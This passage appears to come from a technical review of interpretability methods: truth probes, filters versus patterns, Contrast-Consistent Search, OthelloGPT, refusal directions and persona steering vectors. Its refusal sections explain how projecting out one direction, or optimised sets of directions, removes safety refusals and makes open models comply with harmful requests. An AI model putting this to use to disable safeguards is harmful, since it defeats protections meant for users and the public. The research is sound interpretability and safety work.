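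More recent work has addressed why different topics might share a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false, so the truth of earlier statements helps to predict the next one. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues report a matching pattern in pretrained language models. This mechanism gives a reason to expect topics to share a direction, but it would presumably also produce directions for other properties that stay constant through a document, such as its author's political views.

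A survey by Lee and colleagues lists a 2025 paper by Nguyen and Leng that found linear representations of both truthfulness and honesty in the same three LLaMA-2 models. The two representations could still have different directions.

### Changing the model's answer

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether adding a probe's direction to the activations changed whether the model labelled the Spanish translation statements true or false. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. An effect of 0 in the table means the intervention changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

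| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
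| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The logistic probes classified the statements about as accurately as the difference-of-means probes, but their directions had much less effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. A successful intervention should be interpreted cautiously, because the direction in the last row, which came from text with no factual content, achieved 0.70 even though its probe classified truth poorly. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the translation statements, so this test can hardly separate their effects.

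### More dimensions than examples

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 200 statements with activations in 4,096 dimensions. Adding a vector n to the weights leaves all the training scores the same if n · h_i = 0 for every statement i, where h_i is the statement's activation vector. This gives 200 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, so the solutions form a subspace of at least 4,096 − 200 = 3,896 dimensions. The training data contain no information about the component of the probe's weights in this subspace.

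Two probes with different weights can give the same scores to some statements and disagree about others. Suppose a true statement has activation (1, 0, 2) and a false one has (0, 1, 1). The weights (1, −1, 0) and (−1, −2, 1) both give the true statement a score of 1 and the false one a score of −1. The cosine between these weight vectors is only 0.29, but the scores match because the vectors differ by (−2, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to both activations. For a new activation (1, 0, 0), the first probe gives a score of 1 and the second gives −1, so they disagree about whether the statement is true.

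The fitting procedure determines which of these weights the probe uses. A common choice is to add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss. Any component of w perpendicular to all the training activations would increase the penalty without improving any training prediction, so the best penalised weights have no such component. In the example, the shortest weight vector that gives scores of 1 and −1 is (2/3, −7/6, 1/6). Gradient descent without a penalty leaves the perpendicular component at its initial value. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours vectors with many zeros and can lead to another direction. These rules may help a probe generalise, but they favour some weights over others without using any evidence about truth.

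Two hundred activations in 4,096 dimensions are generally linearly independent, so a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of them, including a random one. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the usual argument for linear probes: a more expressive probe could memorise an arbitrary task and reveal little about the model. With so few examples, a linear probe can memorise them too, so only its accuracy on held-out statements is informative.

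Published datasets can have fewer statements than the model's activations have dimensions. Marks and Tegmark trained on 80 percent of the 1,980 statements in their "larger than" dataset, or 1,584. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so a probe's weights are undetermined along at least 3,536 of them. Training on more than 5,120 varied statements would remove the exact ambiguity, but weights along directions in which the activations barely vary would still be hard to estimate.

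### Filters and patterns

More data does not make the weights of a probe point from false towards true. Suppose the class means differ by δ = (1, 0), so that truth affects only the first coordinate. Within each class, let both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the classes are Gaussian, equally common and share this covariance matrix Σ, the best linear readout is

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.19) × (1, −0.9) ≈ (5.26, −4.74).

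The second coordinate gets almost as much weight as the first, although its average is the same for true and false statements. It is useful because the two coordinates share noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the classes at 1 and reduces the variance within each class from 1 to 0.19. Accuracy rises from about 69 percent with the first coordinate alone to about 87 percent.

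Multiplying the weights by the covariance gives back the class difference:

Σw = (5.26 − 0.9 × 4.74, 0.9 × 5.26 − 4.74) = (1, 0).

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They call w a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, and Σw a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the measurements. A filter can have large weights on channels that contain only noise. These weights don't harm prediction, but they would mislead a surgeon who used them to locate a function in the brain.

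The filter is a readout vector and the pattern is a displacement, so they transform differently under a change of coordinates. Converting one into the other requires the covariance of the activations.

Marks and Tegmark prove that with Gaussian classes of equal covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ. This suggests an explanation for their intervention results. In the numerical example, scaling w as they did gives (0.55, −0.50). Adding this vector raises the logistic probe's score exactly as much as adding (1, 0) does, but it moves the activation only about half the distance from the false mean to the true mean. It also shifts the second coordinate, which is unrelated to truth. If the later layers computed truth scores with the probe's weights, the two interventions would work equally well, but in LLaMA-2-13B they clearly did not.

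The gap between filters and patterns is large in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The probes separate hidden states labelled "recovering" from those labelled "failed", so they concern task success, not truth. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models.

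Each of those probes was trained five times on overlapping parts of the data. For the two least similar versions, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns. An observation in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) helps to explain the difference: the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. With the covariance computed from the training data,

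Σw = (1/n) Σ_i (h_i − μ)(s_i − s̄),

where μ is the mean activation and s̄ the mean score. Two weight vectors that give the same training scores therefore have the same pattern. In the three-dimensional example, (1, −1, 0) and (−1, −2, 1) both have the pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which is half the difference of means. The pattern removes the ambiguity in the weights, but when the scores closely follow the labels it is little more than an indirect way to calculate a difference of means.

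Which vector to use depends on the purpose. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) constructs a continuous family of directions from the filter to the pattern, and reports that results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, improved steadily towards the pattern. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, found that a trained probe's gender direction captured little of what the model used to choose between "her" and "his". RLACE, a method that looks for the direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from separating the two classes, did much better. In follow-up tests on other models, the difference of means came close to RLACE and took far less computation. He later added that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests, so even a direction that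 works well on simple sentences does not fully account for gender in the model. The filter remains the better choice for classifying new examples from the training distribution.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Labels are a problem for truth probes, because people can label only what they themselves know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". Subtracting the mean activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and likewise for "No", removes the average effect of the final word. A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

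[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to one, so the second term penalises uncertainty. The loss is 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5), 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1) and 1.45 for (0.9, 0.9). The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true, and Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

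Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They argued that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy.

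In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss provides no such protection. For any yes-or-no property g of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe can have p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero, its minimum. They also proved that, for a symmetrised version of the loss, any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but classifies the questions in an arbitrary way.

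Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not be linear and that training may not find them. On a small dataset, though, requiring the probe to be linear rules out few labellings. For example, 600 questions produce 1,200 activations. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can generally give each pair scores of S and −S, with S of either sign. Subtracting the means also requires the values of S to sum to zero, but any labelling that includes both answers can meet this condition. If all the scores are large in magnitude, the loss is close to zero for every such labelling. Most of these probes would be useless on new questions. Farquhar and colleagues then showed by experiment that which probe training finds depends on how prominent different features are in the activations.

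In one experiment, researchers appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the random word with 100 percent accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, was more resistant but showed the same pattern once the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Logistic regression trained on correct labels predicted sentiment well throughout, so the activations still contained that information.

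Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a second interpretation of the Alice result. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, and the probe may just detect whether the two words match. Under either interpretation, the probe has not found the sentiment of the review.

Burns had already replied to this kind of objection in 2022, arguing that there may be several truth-like features, but few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set is consistent in the same way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises activations within clusters to weaken distracting features, but accepts that the most prominent remaining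 feature may not be knowledge. The normalisation should help with "Banana" and "Shed", which split the activations into two obvious groups, but it doesn't give a criterion for distinguishing the model's knowledge from a simulated character's beliefs.

Other findings suggest that the consistency condition contributed little to the original results. CCS and principal component analysis, which ignores the condition, agreed with each other more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons, who calculated from Burns and colleagues' data that principal components were 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's effectiveness may come from constructing the pairs of statements.

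### Choosing the feature to decode

Even with correct labels, a probe's result depends on how the researcher defines the feature. The clearest case is OthelloGPT, a small transformer with 512-dimensional activations that predicts legal Othello moves from a list of earlier moves. Its training data never described the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the colour of each tile from the activations, while linear probes did poorly.

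Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels that linear probes were trained to predict for each tile of an Othello board. Probes for "black, white or empty" were 62 to 75 percent accurate, which is not far above the 62 percent achieved by guessing the most common state of each tile at each move. Probes for "mine, yours or empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move, were 91 percent accurate at the first layer and reached 99 percent in later layers.

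The two descriptions of a piece, "black or white" and "mine or yours", contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert between them. Let m be 1 for my piece and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black when the product mt is 1, so the points (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are black, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are white. No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, and if all four are equally common, a logistic probe's best weights are zero. If the researcher used only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label, and the linear probe for black would succeed. Whether the probe fails therefore depends on the set of inputs as well as on the feature.

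Nanda and colleagues also added the probes' weight vectors to the activations to change a tile from one player's colour to the other's. The average number of errors in the predicted legal moves, measured against the altered board, fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10. In this network, the method worked about as well as a more complicated one based on non-linear probes, although there is no general justification for using a readout vector as a displacement. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that the models learned highly similar board features.

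### Conclusions that do not depend on the weights

If a truth probe is 95 percent accurate on held-out statements, the labels can be linearly decoded from that layer's activations on that distribution of statements. This is true whichever of the many suitable weight vectors the fitting procedure chose. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy is a lower bound on what the best linear probe could achieve, and it would not change under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

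A researcher can check without labels whether the probe's output for a new statement depends on the arbitrary part of the weights. The new activation splits into a part within the span of the training activations and a part perpendicular to it. All weight vectors that give the same training scores (with the same offset b) also give the same score to the first part, while only the fitting procedure determines the score of the second. For the activation (1, 0, 0) in the earlier example, the perpendicular part makes up two-thirds of the squared length, which is how the two probes could give different outputs. A monitor trained on sentences about cities and applied to a long negotiation could have the same problem.

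The difference of means is also determined for a stated pair of distributions. According to a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that Marks and Tegmark cite, it is the only single direction whose removal can leave linear probes with no usable information. But it is still a difference between two sets of statements, so calling it truth requires an argument about what else distinguishes them. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, so nearly every true statement in their data is also commonly believed. They acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Doing so would require statements that are true but widely disbelieved, and evidence that the model itself has the correct information.

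## The refusal direction and what a difference of means measures

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. In 2024, researchers claimed that in many models this behaviour depends on a single direction in the activations, which they found by subtracting one average activation from another. For given sets of prompts, a difference of means has one exact value, so it avoids the ambiguity of a probe's weights. It is less clear what this difference measures and whether other directions would affect refusal just as well.

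### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones at many layers and token positions. They then used separate prompts to choose the resulting vector that affected refusal most without greatly changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

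They intervened in two ways. Adding the vector v replaces an activation h by h + v. Projecting it out replaces h by

h − (u · h)u,

where u is v divided by its length, so that the activation no longer has any component along v. For v = (3, 4) and h = (1, 2), adding gives (4, 6) and projecting out gives (−0.32, 0.24). If v were twice as long, the first result would change to (7, 10) and the second would stay the same.

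Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests and answered most harmless ones. Projecting the vector out greatly reduced refusals of the harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B with the vector added refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Projecting the vector out had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

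The size of the effect could depend heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On another benchmark, Llama 2 7B without the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 79.9 percent of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6 percent with its default one. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.8 percent without a system prompt and 79.2 percent with the default.

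Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Yao and colleagues point out that these two claims concern different mathematical objects. The test of sufficiency adds v as a displacement, whose length matters, while the test of necessity projects v out and uses only the line along which v lies. Success in one test does not imply success in the other. For example, if an activation has no component along v, projecting v out changes nothing, yet adding v might still cause a refusal.

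The experiment shows that refusal mostly stops when this component is removed, but it doesn't establish whether removing some other component would stop it too. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say the direction's meaning is unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### What a contrast determines

Suppose that several factors, such as harmfulness, topic and length, each shift the activation along their own direction. Write z_k(x) for the amount of factor k in prompt x, and d_k for its direction:

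h(x) = c + z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + … + z_K(x)d_K,

where c is a constant. Averaging over the prompt distributions P and Q and subtracting gives

v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δ_K d_K, with Δ_k = E_P[z_k] − E_Q[z_k].

The difference of means is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of all factors whose averages differ between the two sets, where each weight is the difference in that factor's average. A factor with the same average in both sets contributes nothing, however much it varies within each. The sum can also include factors the researcher did not have in mind.

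In the refusal experiments, the harmful instructions came from collections written to test safety training, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. One harmful prompt asks for a computer virus, and one harmless prompt asks for two benefits of going to college. The two sets differ in harmfulness, in whether the model is about to refuse, in how often they mention crime, and in who wrote them. The difference of means mixes all of these in unknown proportions.

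Marks and Tegmark's account of truth and close association is one case of this formula. For a case involving refusal, suppose that d₁ stands for harmfulness and d₂ for a topic such as computing, and that they are perpendicular unit vectors. One researcher's harmful prompts mention computers more often than the harmless ones, and another's mention them less often, so that the contrasts are

v₁ = d₁ + 0.5d₂ and v₂ = d₁ − 0.5d₂.

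The cosine between the two directions is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6. Harmfulness contributes the same vector to both contrasts, although the two researchers might conclude from the cosine that they had found different kinds of harmfulness.

As in the case of truth, the two contrasts span a plane that contains the harmfulness direction, though neither contrast is that direction. Averaging them gives d₁ only because the topic differences are equal and opposite. If the second contrast were d₁ − 0.2d₂, the plane would be the same, but the average would be d₁ + 0.15d₂. We can't tell from the vectors alone whether the topic differences cancel. The vectors would also be the same if v₁ and v₂ were two separate factors and each researcher had varied only one of them.

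### Balanced prompts

A researcher who can name the factors can design the prompts to separate them. To separate harmfulness from topic, the researcher can write the same number of prompts for each combination of harmful or harmless and computing or cooking. The harmful and harmless sets then contain the same proportion of computing prompts, so Δ₂ = 0 and the difference of means is d₁. Regrouping the same prompts by topic gives d₂.

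The four averages also show whether the effects of harmfulness and topic are additive. If they are, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the same vector for computing as for cooking. If the two vectors differ, harmfulness has no single direction that applies to both topics, and the balanced difference is an average of two different vectors.

*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates the method with a behavioural experiment. The original prompts gave a model hidden instructions that were either harmless and suited to its assigned role, or harmful and unsuited to it, so either factor could have caused a difference in how often the model disclosed them. The researchers then wrote prompts for the two missing combinations and found that harmfulness and a poor fit with the role each increased disclosure.

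Refusal is harder to balance than topic, because the model's behaviour determines which prompts count as refused. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model had refused them. If refusal simply added a fixed vector to the activations, subtracting the mean activation for complied-with prompts from the mean for refused prompts would give the same direction for harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.28. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, since even repeated estimates of the direction for harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with one another. The refused and complied-with prompts probably also differ in other ways. For example, harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, as in a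 question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used token positions to separate the two factors. They found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the end of the markers that follow it cluster by whether the model refuses. Adding the direction from either position can cause refusal, so counting refusals alone would not have distinguished them. In a task designed to separate harmfulness from refusal, however, the two directions had opposite effects.

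Balancing a prompt set controls only for factors that someone has identified. Even if every topic has equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions, the harmful ones might be worded more rudely, and the difference of means would also reflect rudeness.

### Cones of refusal directions

A difference of means is one way to find a vector that affects refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to search for vectors that increase refusal when added and, when projected out, reduce refusal of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless requests largely unchanged.

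The optimised directions worked about as well as the difference of means, or better, and had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, projecting out the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while projecting out the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. This may be because the difference of means contains factors not needed for refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They describe each region as a cone, which consists of all the combinations

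λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the b_i are perpendicular unit vectors. In two dimensions, the cone with edges (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a quarter of the plane. It contains (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1) or (−1, 0), whereas the subspace spanned by the same edges contains all four. With five perpendicular edges, the cone covers only one thirty-second of the directions in its five-dimensional subspace. The restriction to non-negative coefficients is important because the reverse of a vector that promotes refusal would be expected to suppress it.

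They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, and checked 256 randomly sampled directions from each cone. As the number of dimensions grew, the effect weakened and more of the sampled directions had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, performance declined substantially beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations also have more dimensions.

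A cone of effective directions does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model computes a single score, h₁ + h₂, and refuses whenever it exceeds 1.2. A harmful request has activation (1, 1), with a score of 2. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), with a score of 1, and projecting out (0, 1) also leaves a score of 1. Projecting out any direction between them leaves a score between 0 and 1, so the model no longer refuses in any of these cases. Adding a sufficiently long vector along any of these directions to (0, 0) also causes refusal. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, although it uses only one readout vector, (1, 1).

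Suppose the same example has five coordinates, the score is their sum, and the harmful activation is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). This also gives a cone, but a weaker one, because projecting out one edge removes only a fifth of the score, compared with half in two dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise found that effectiveness tends to fail first at the edges. The edges are not unique, since any narrower cone inside a refusal cone is also a refusal cone.

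### Perpendicular directions that interact

To find out whether the directions act separately, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a refusal direction r perpendicular to the difference of means v. Projecting out v leaves the activation's component along r unchanged at that layer, because r · v = 0. But later layers can mix the two. Suppose the first coordinate is the component along v, the second is the component along r, and the next layer adds the first to the second. The activation (2, 1) then becomes (2, 3). Projecting out v beforehand gives (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the component along r ends up as 1 instead of 3.

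They observed this kind of interaction on 128 harmful instructions. Projecting out either direction made activations in later layers less aligned with the other. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions meet it if projecting out either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer considered.

With this condition, the search found several approximately independent directions, and each reduced refusal far more than a random vector did. Directions found later had smaller effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together reduced refusal further, and removing four or more reduced it more than removing the difference of means alone.

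These results are better evidence against a unique direction than the cones are, because they rule out that every effective vector works by changing the component along v. But several independent components could still contribute to a single final decision. In the example with the score h₁ + h₂, the two coordinates do not affect each other, and removing both reduces the score more than removing one. All the searches also used the same target responses, generated with the difference of means. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

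### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a text-only model is asked to watch a video or a user writes "translate this" without including any text. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, unsupported requests, incomplete requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, and compared 32 prompts from each category with 32 benign ones.

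They describe the typical cosine between two categories in Gemma as 0.4 to 0.6. The 55 pairs in their full table have a median cosine of 0.57 and range from −0.06 (incomplete requests and harmless lookalikes) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime). Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because directions estimated from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

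Ten of the 11 categories used benign prompts from the same pool, which affects how to interpret the cosines. If two categories' average activations are as far from each other as each is from the benign average, the three averages form an equilateral triangle. The two differences of means then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5. A cosine of about 0.5 therefore does not require a common refusal component.

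Steering along the different directions had similar effects on whether the models refused. At the main strength that Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of harmful requests and 93 percent of benign ones. They interpret this as a single control with one trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which means declining requests that the model should answer. But when a model refuses almost everything, differences between the directions' effects are hard to see. At a moderate strength, one table lists over-refusal rates from 38 to 82 percent, with refusal rates of 91 to 99 percent. The exact values are uncertain because the table does not fit the stated starting rates of 50 percent, but Joad and colleagues accept that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

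Projecting directions out gave clearer differences between categories. In a test of requests that Gemma had previously refused, it answered every request about crimes and hate speech once a direction for safety refusals was removed. It still refused 34 to 45 percent of requests in the four categories that involve missing information or abilities.

A model with two separate triggers would behave this way. Suppose it refuses if either h₁ or h₂ exceeds 1, where h₁ tracks harm and h₂ tracks missing information. Adding either (2, 0) or (0, 2) to the activation (0, 0) causes refusal, so the two directions look interchangeable under steering. Projecting out the first coordinate stops refusals at (2, 0) but not at (0, 2), so the removal experiment distinguishes them.

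Projection results also depended on the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues computed two safety directions from the same dataset, WildGuardMix. Removing one from Gemma stopped 75.8 percent of refusals in a pool of all 11 categories, while removing the other stopped 1.8 percent. It is therefore risky to infer from one failed removal that a category has its own mechanism.

The directions also affected how the models refused. When steered along the direction for questions that treat a chatbot as human, Gemma attributed every sampled refusal to its limited abilities, even when the request was harmful. The direction for incomplete requests led it to say that it didn't understand. The 11 directions therefore look nearly equivalent only if the experimenter counts refusals without reading the answers.

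To explain the similar refusal rates, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked 16,384 dictionary features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. The top 1,000 features for any two categories had between 731 and 977 in common, whereas two random lists of that length would share about 61. They also report that nearly 900 features appeared in all 11 lists, but this can't be right, because the lists for one pair of categories share only 731.

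Two categories can use the same features but have different directions. For example, if they use the same two perpendicular features with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), the cosine between their directions is 0.6. It is also uncertain whether the dictionary features are the model's own units, because dictionary training may not have a unique solution.

### Whether refusal is one-dimensional

Part of this dispute comes from two meanings of "one-dimensional", which can describe either the measured effect or the activations. If the experimenter records only the probability of refusal, every intervention moves the result along a single scale. The effect is then one-dimensional by construction, which is little evidence about the activations. For a model that refuses according to the score w · h, all added vectors v with the same value of w · v have the same effect. In 4,096 dimensions, these vectors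 form a flat 4,095-dimensional set.

Arditi and colleagues' finding is more substantial than this because one fixed vector worked across many different requests, which could have needed different vectors. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, 2026) makes this idea precise by defining steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control a behaviour reliably. Refusals from safety training needed one dimension, although several distinct directions provided comparable control. Even five dimensions did not capture the full range of refusals in general contexts.

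Wang's result for safety refusals is compatible with both the single-direction claim and the cones, because one direction is sufficient and many directions can work. The result for general refusals also fits Joad and colleagues' finding that some categories of refusal continued after they removed a safety direction. It fits less easily with their finding that any of 11 directions could raise refusal to nearly 100 percent, although making a model refuse everything is easier than controlling when and how it refuses.

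Some evidence that refusal involves more than one dimension comes from measuring how activations vary. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes more principal components to account for 80 percent of the variance in activations for mistaken refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. However, mistaken refusals may occur on more varied topics, and differences in topic add variance whether or not they affect refusal. We therefore can't infer from the number of components how many dimensions an intervention needs.

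The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers trained the model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the concentrated refusal direction in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to training examples whose refusals began with the same few phrases. More varied openings could spread the changes in activations over more dimensions and make refusal harder to remove by projecting out a vector. This evidence from one model suggests that a single refusal direction is partly a product of the training data and need not appear in every model that refuses.

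A researcher who knows only the subspace that a set of contrasts spans can still measure how much of an activation lies in it, check whether a new category's direction falls within it, and test whether removing all of it stops refusal. None of these results depends on which axes describe the subspace. However, removing the subspace also removes every other factor it contains. In the example with d₁ ± 0.5d₂, the model would lose the distinction between computing and other topics along with the one between harmful and harmless requests.

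## Personality-trait steering and vectors that produce the same output

Several different directions can control refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that, for every personality-trait steering vector, infinitely many others produce the same output. Their proof works for small changes to a single prompt's activation, but extending it to many prompts requires a condition that they did not test. Their experiments mostly score traits such as formality, and these scores capture much less than the full output.

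### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control character traits in language models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to produce two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector v is the difference between their means. Like the refusal direction, v also includes any differences between the groups other than the trait.

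Adding αv to the activations strengthens the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can accidentally change a model's character, and the textbook suggests that steering with a negative α might correct such changes without retraining.

Persona vectors can also be used to monitor a model, since the dot product of v with an activation gives a score for the trait, just as a difference-of-means probe gives a score for truth.

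The textbook also describes later work in which researchers used the Big Five model of personality, which rates people on five dimensions such as extraversion. They extracted a vector for each end of each dimension, ten in all, and found that they could control several traits at once by adding and subtracting these vectors.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath represent the model's output by its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. The Jacobian J(x) for prompt x is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which a token's logit changes as a coordinate changes. For a small steering strength α,

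o(h(x) + αv) ≈ o(h(x)) + αJ(x)v,

where o stands for the logits. Now take any vector n in the null space of J(x), so that J(x)n = 0. Then

J(x)(v + n) = J(x)v + J(x)n = J(x)v,

and to this approximation v and v + n have the same effect. So does v + βn for any number β, which gives infinitely many vectors. If J(x) has rank r, meaning that the logits respond to r independent directions, the vectors equivalent to v form a flat set of d − r dimensions.

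Equivalent vectors can even be perpendicular, like (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the refusal example with the score h₁ + h₂. They are equivalent because their difference, (1, −1), is in the null space of J = (1 1). *Recoverability Is a Subspace Property* (2026), a paper on estimating the state of physical systems, uses the same matrix to show that an output can respond to each coordinate on its own and still have a null space.

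This argument applies only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical sizes of about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates, so the Jacobian has many more rows than columns and could have full rank. They infer a lower effective rank from other research on neural networks and from their own measurements.

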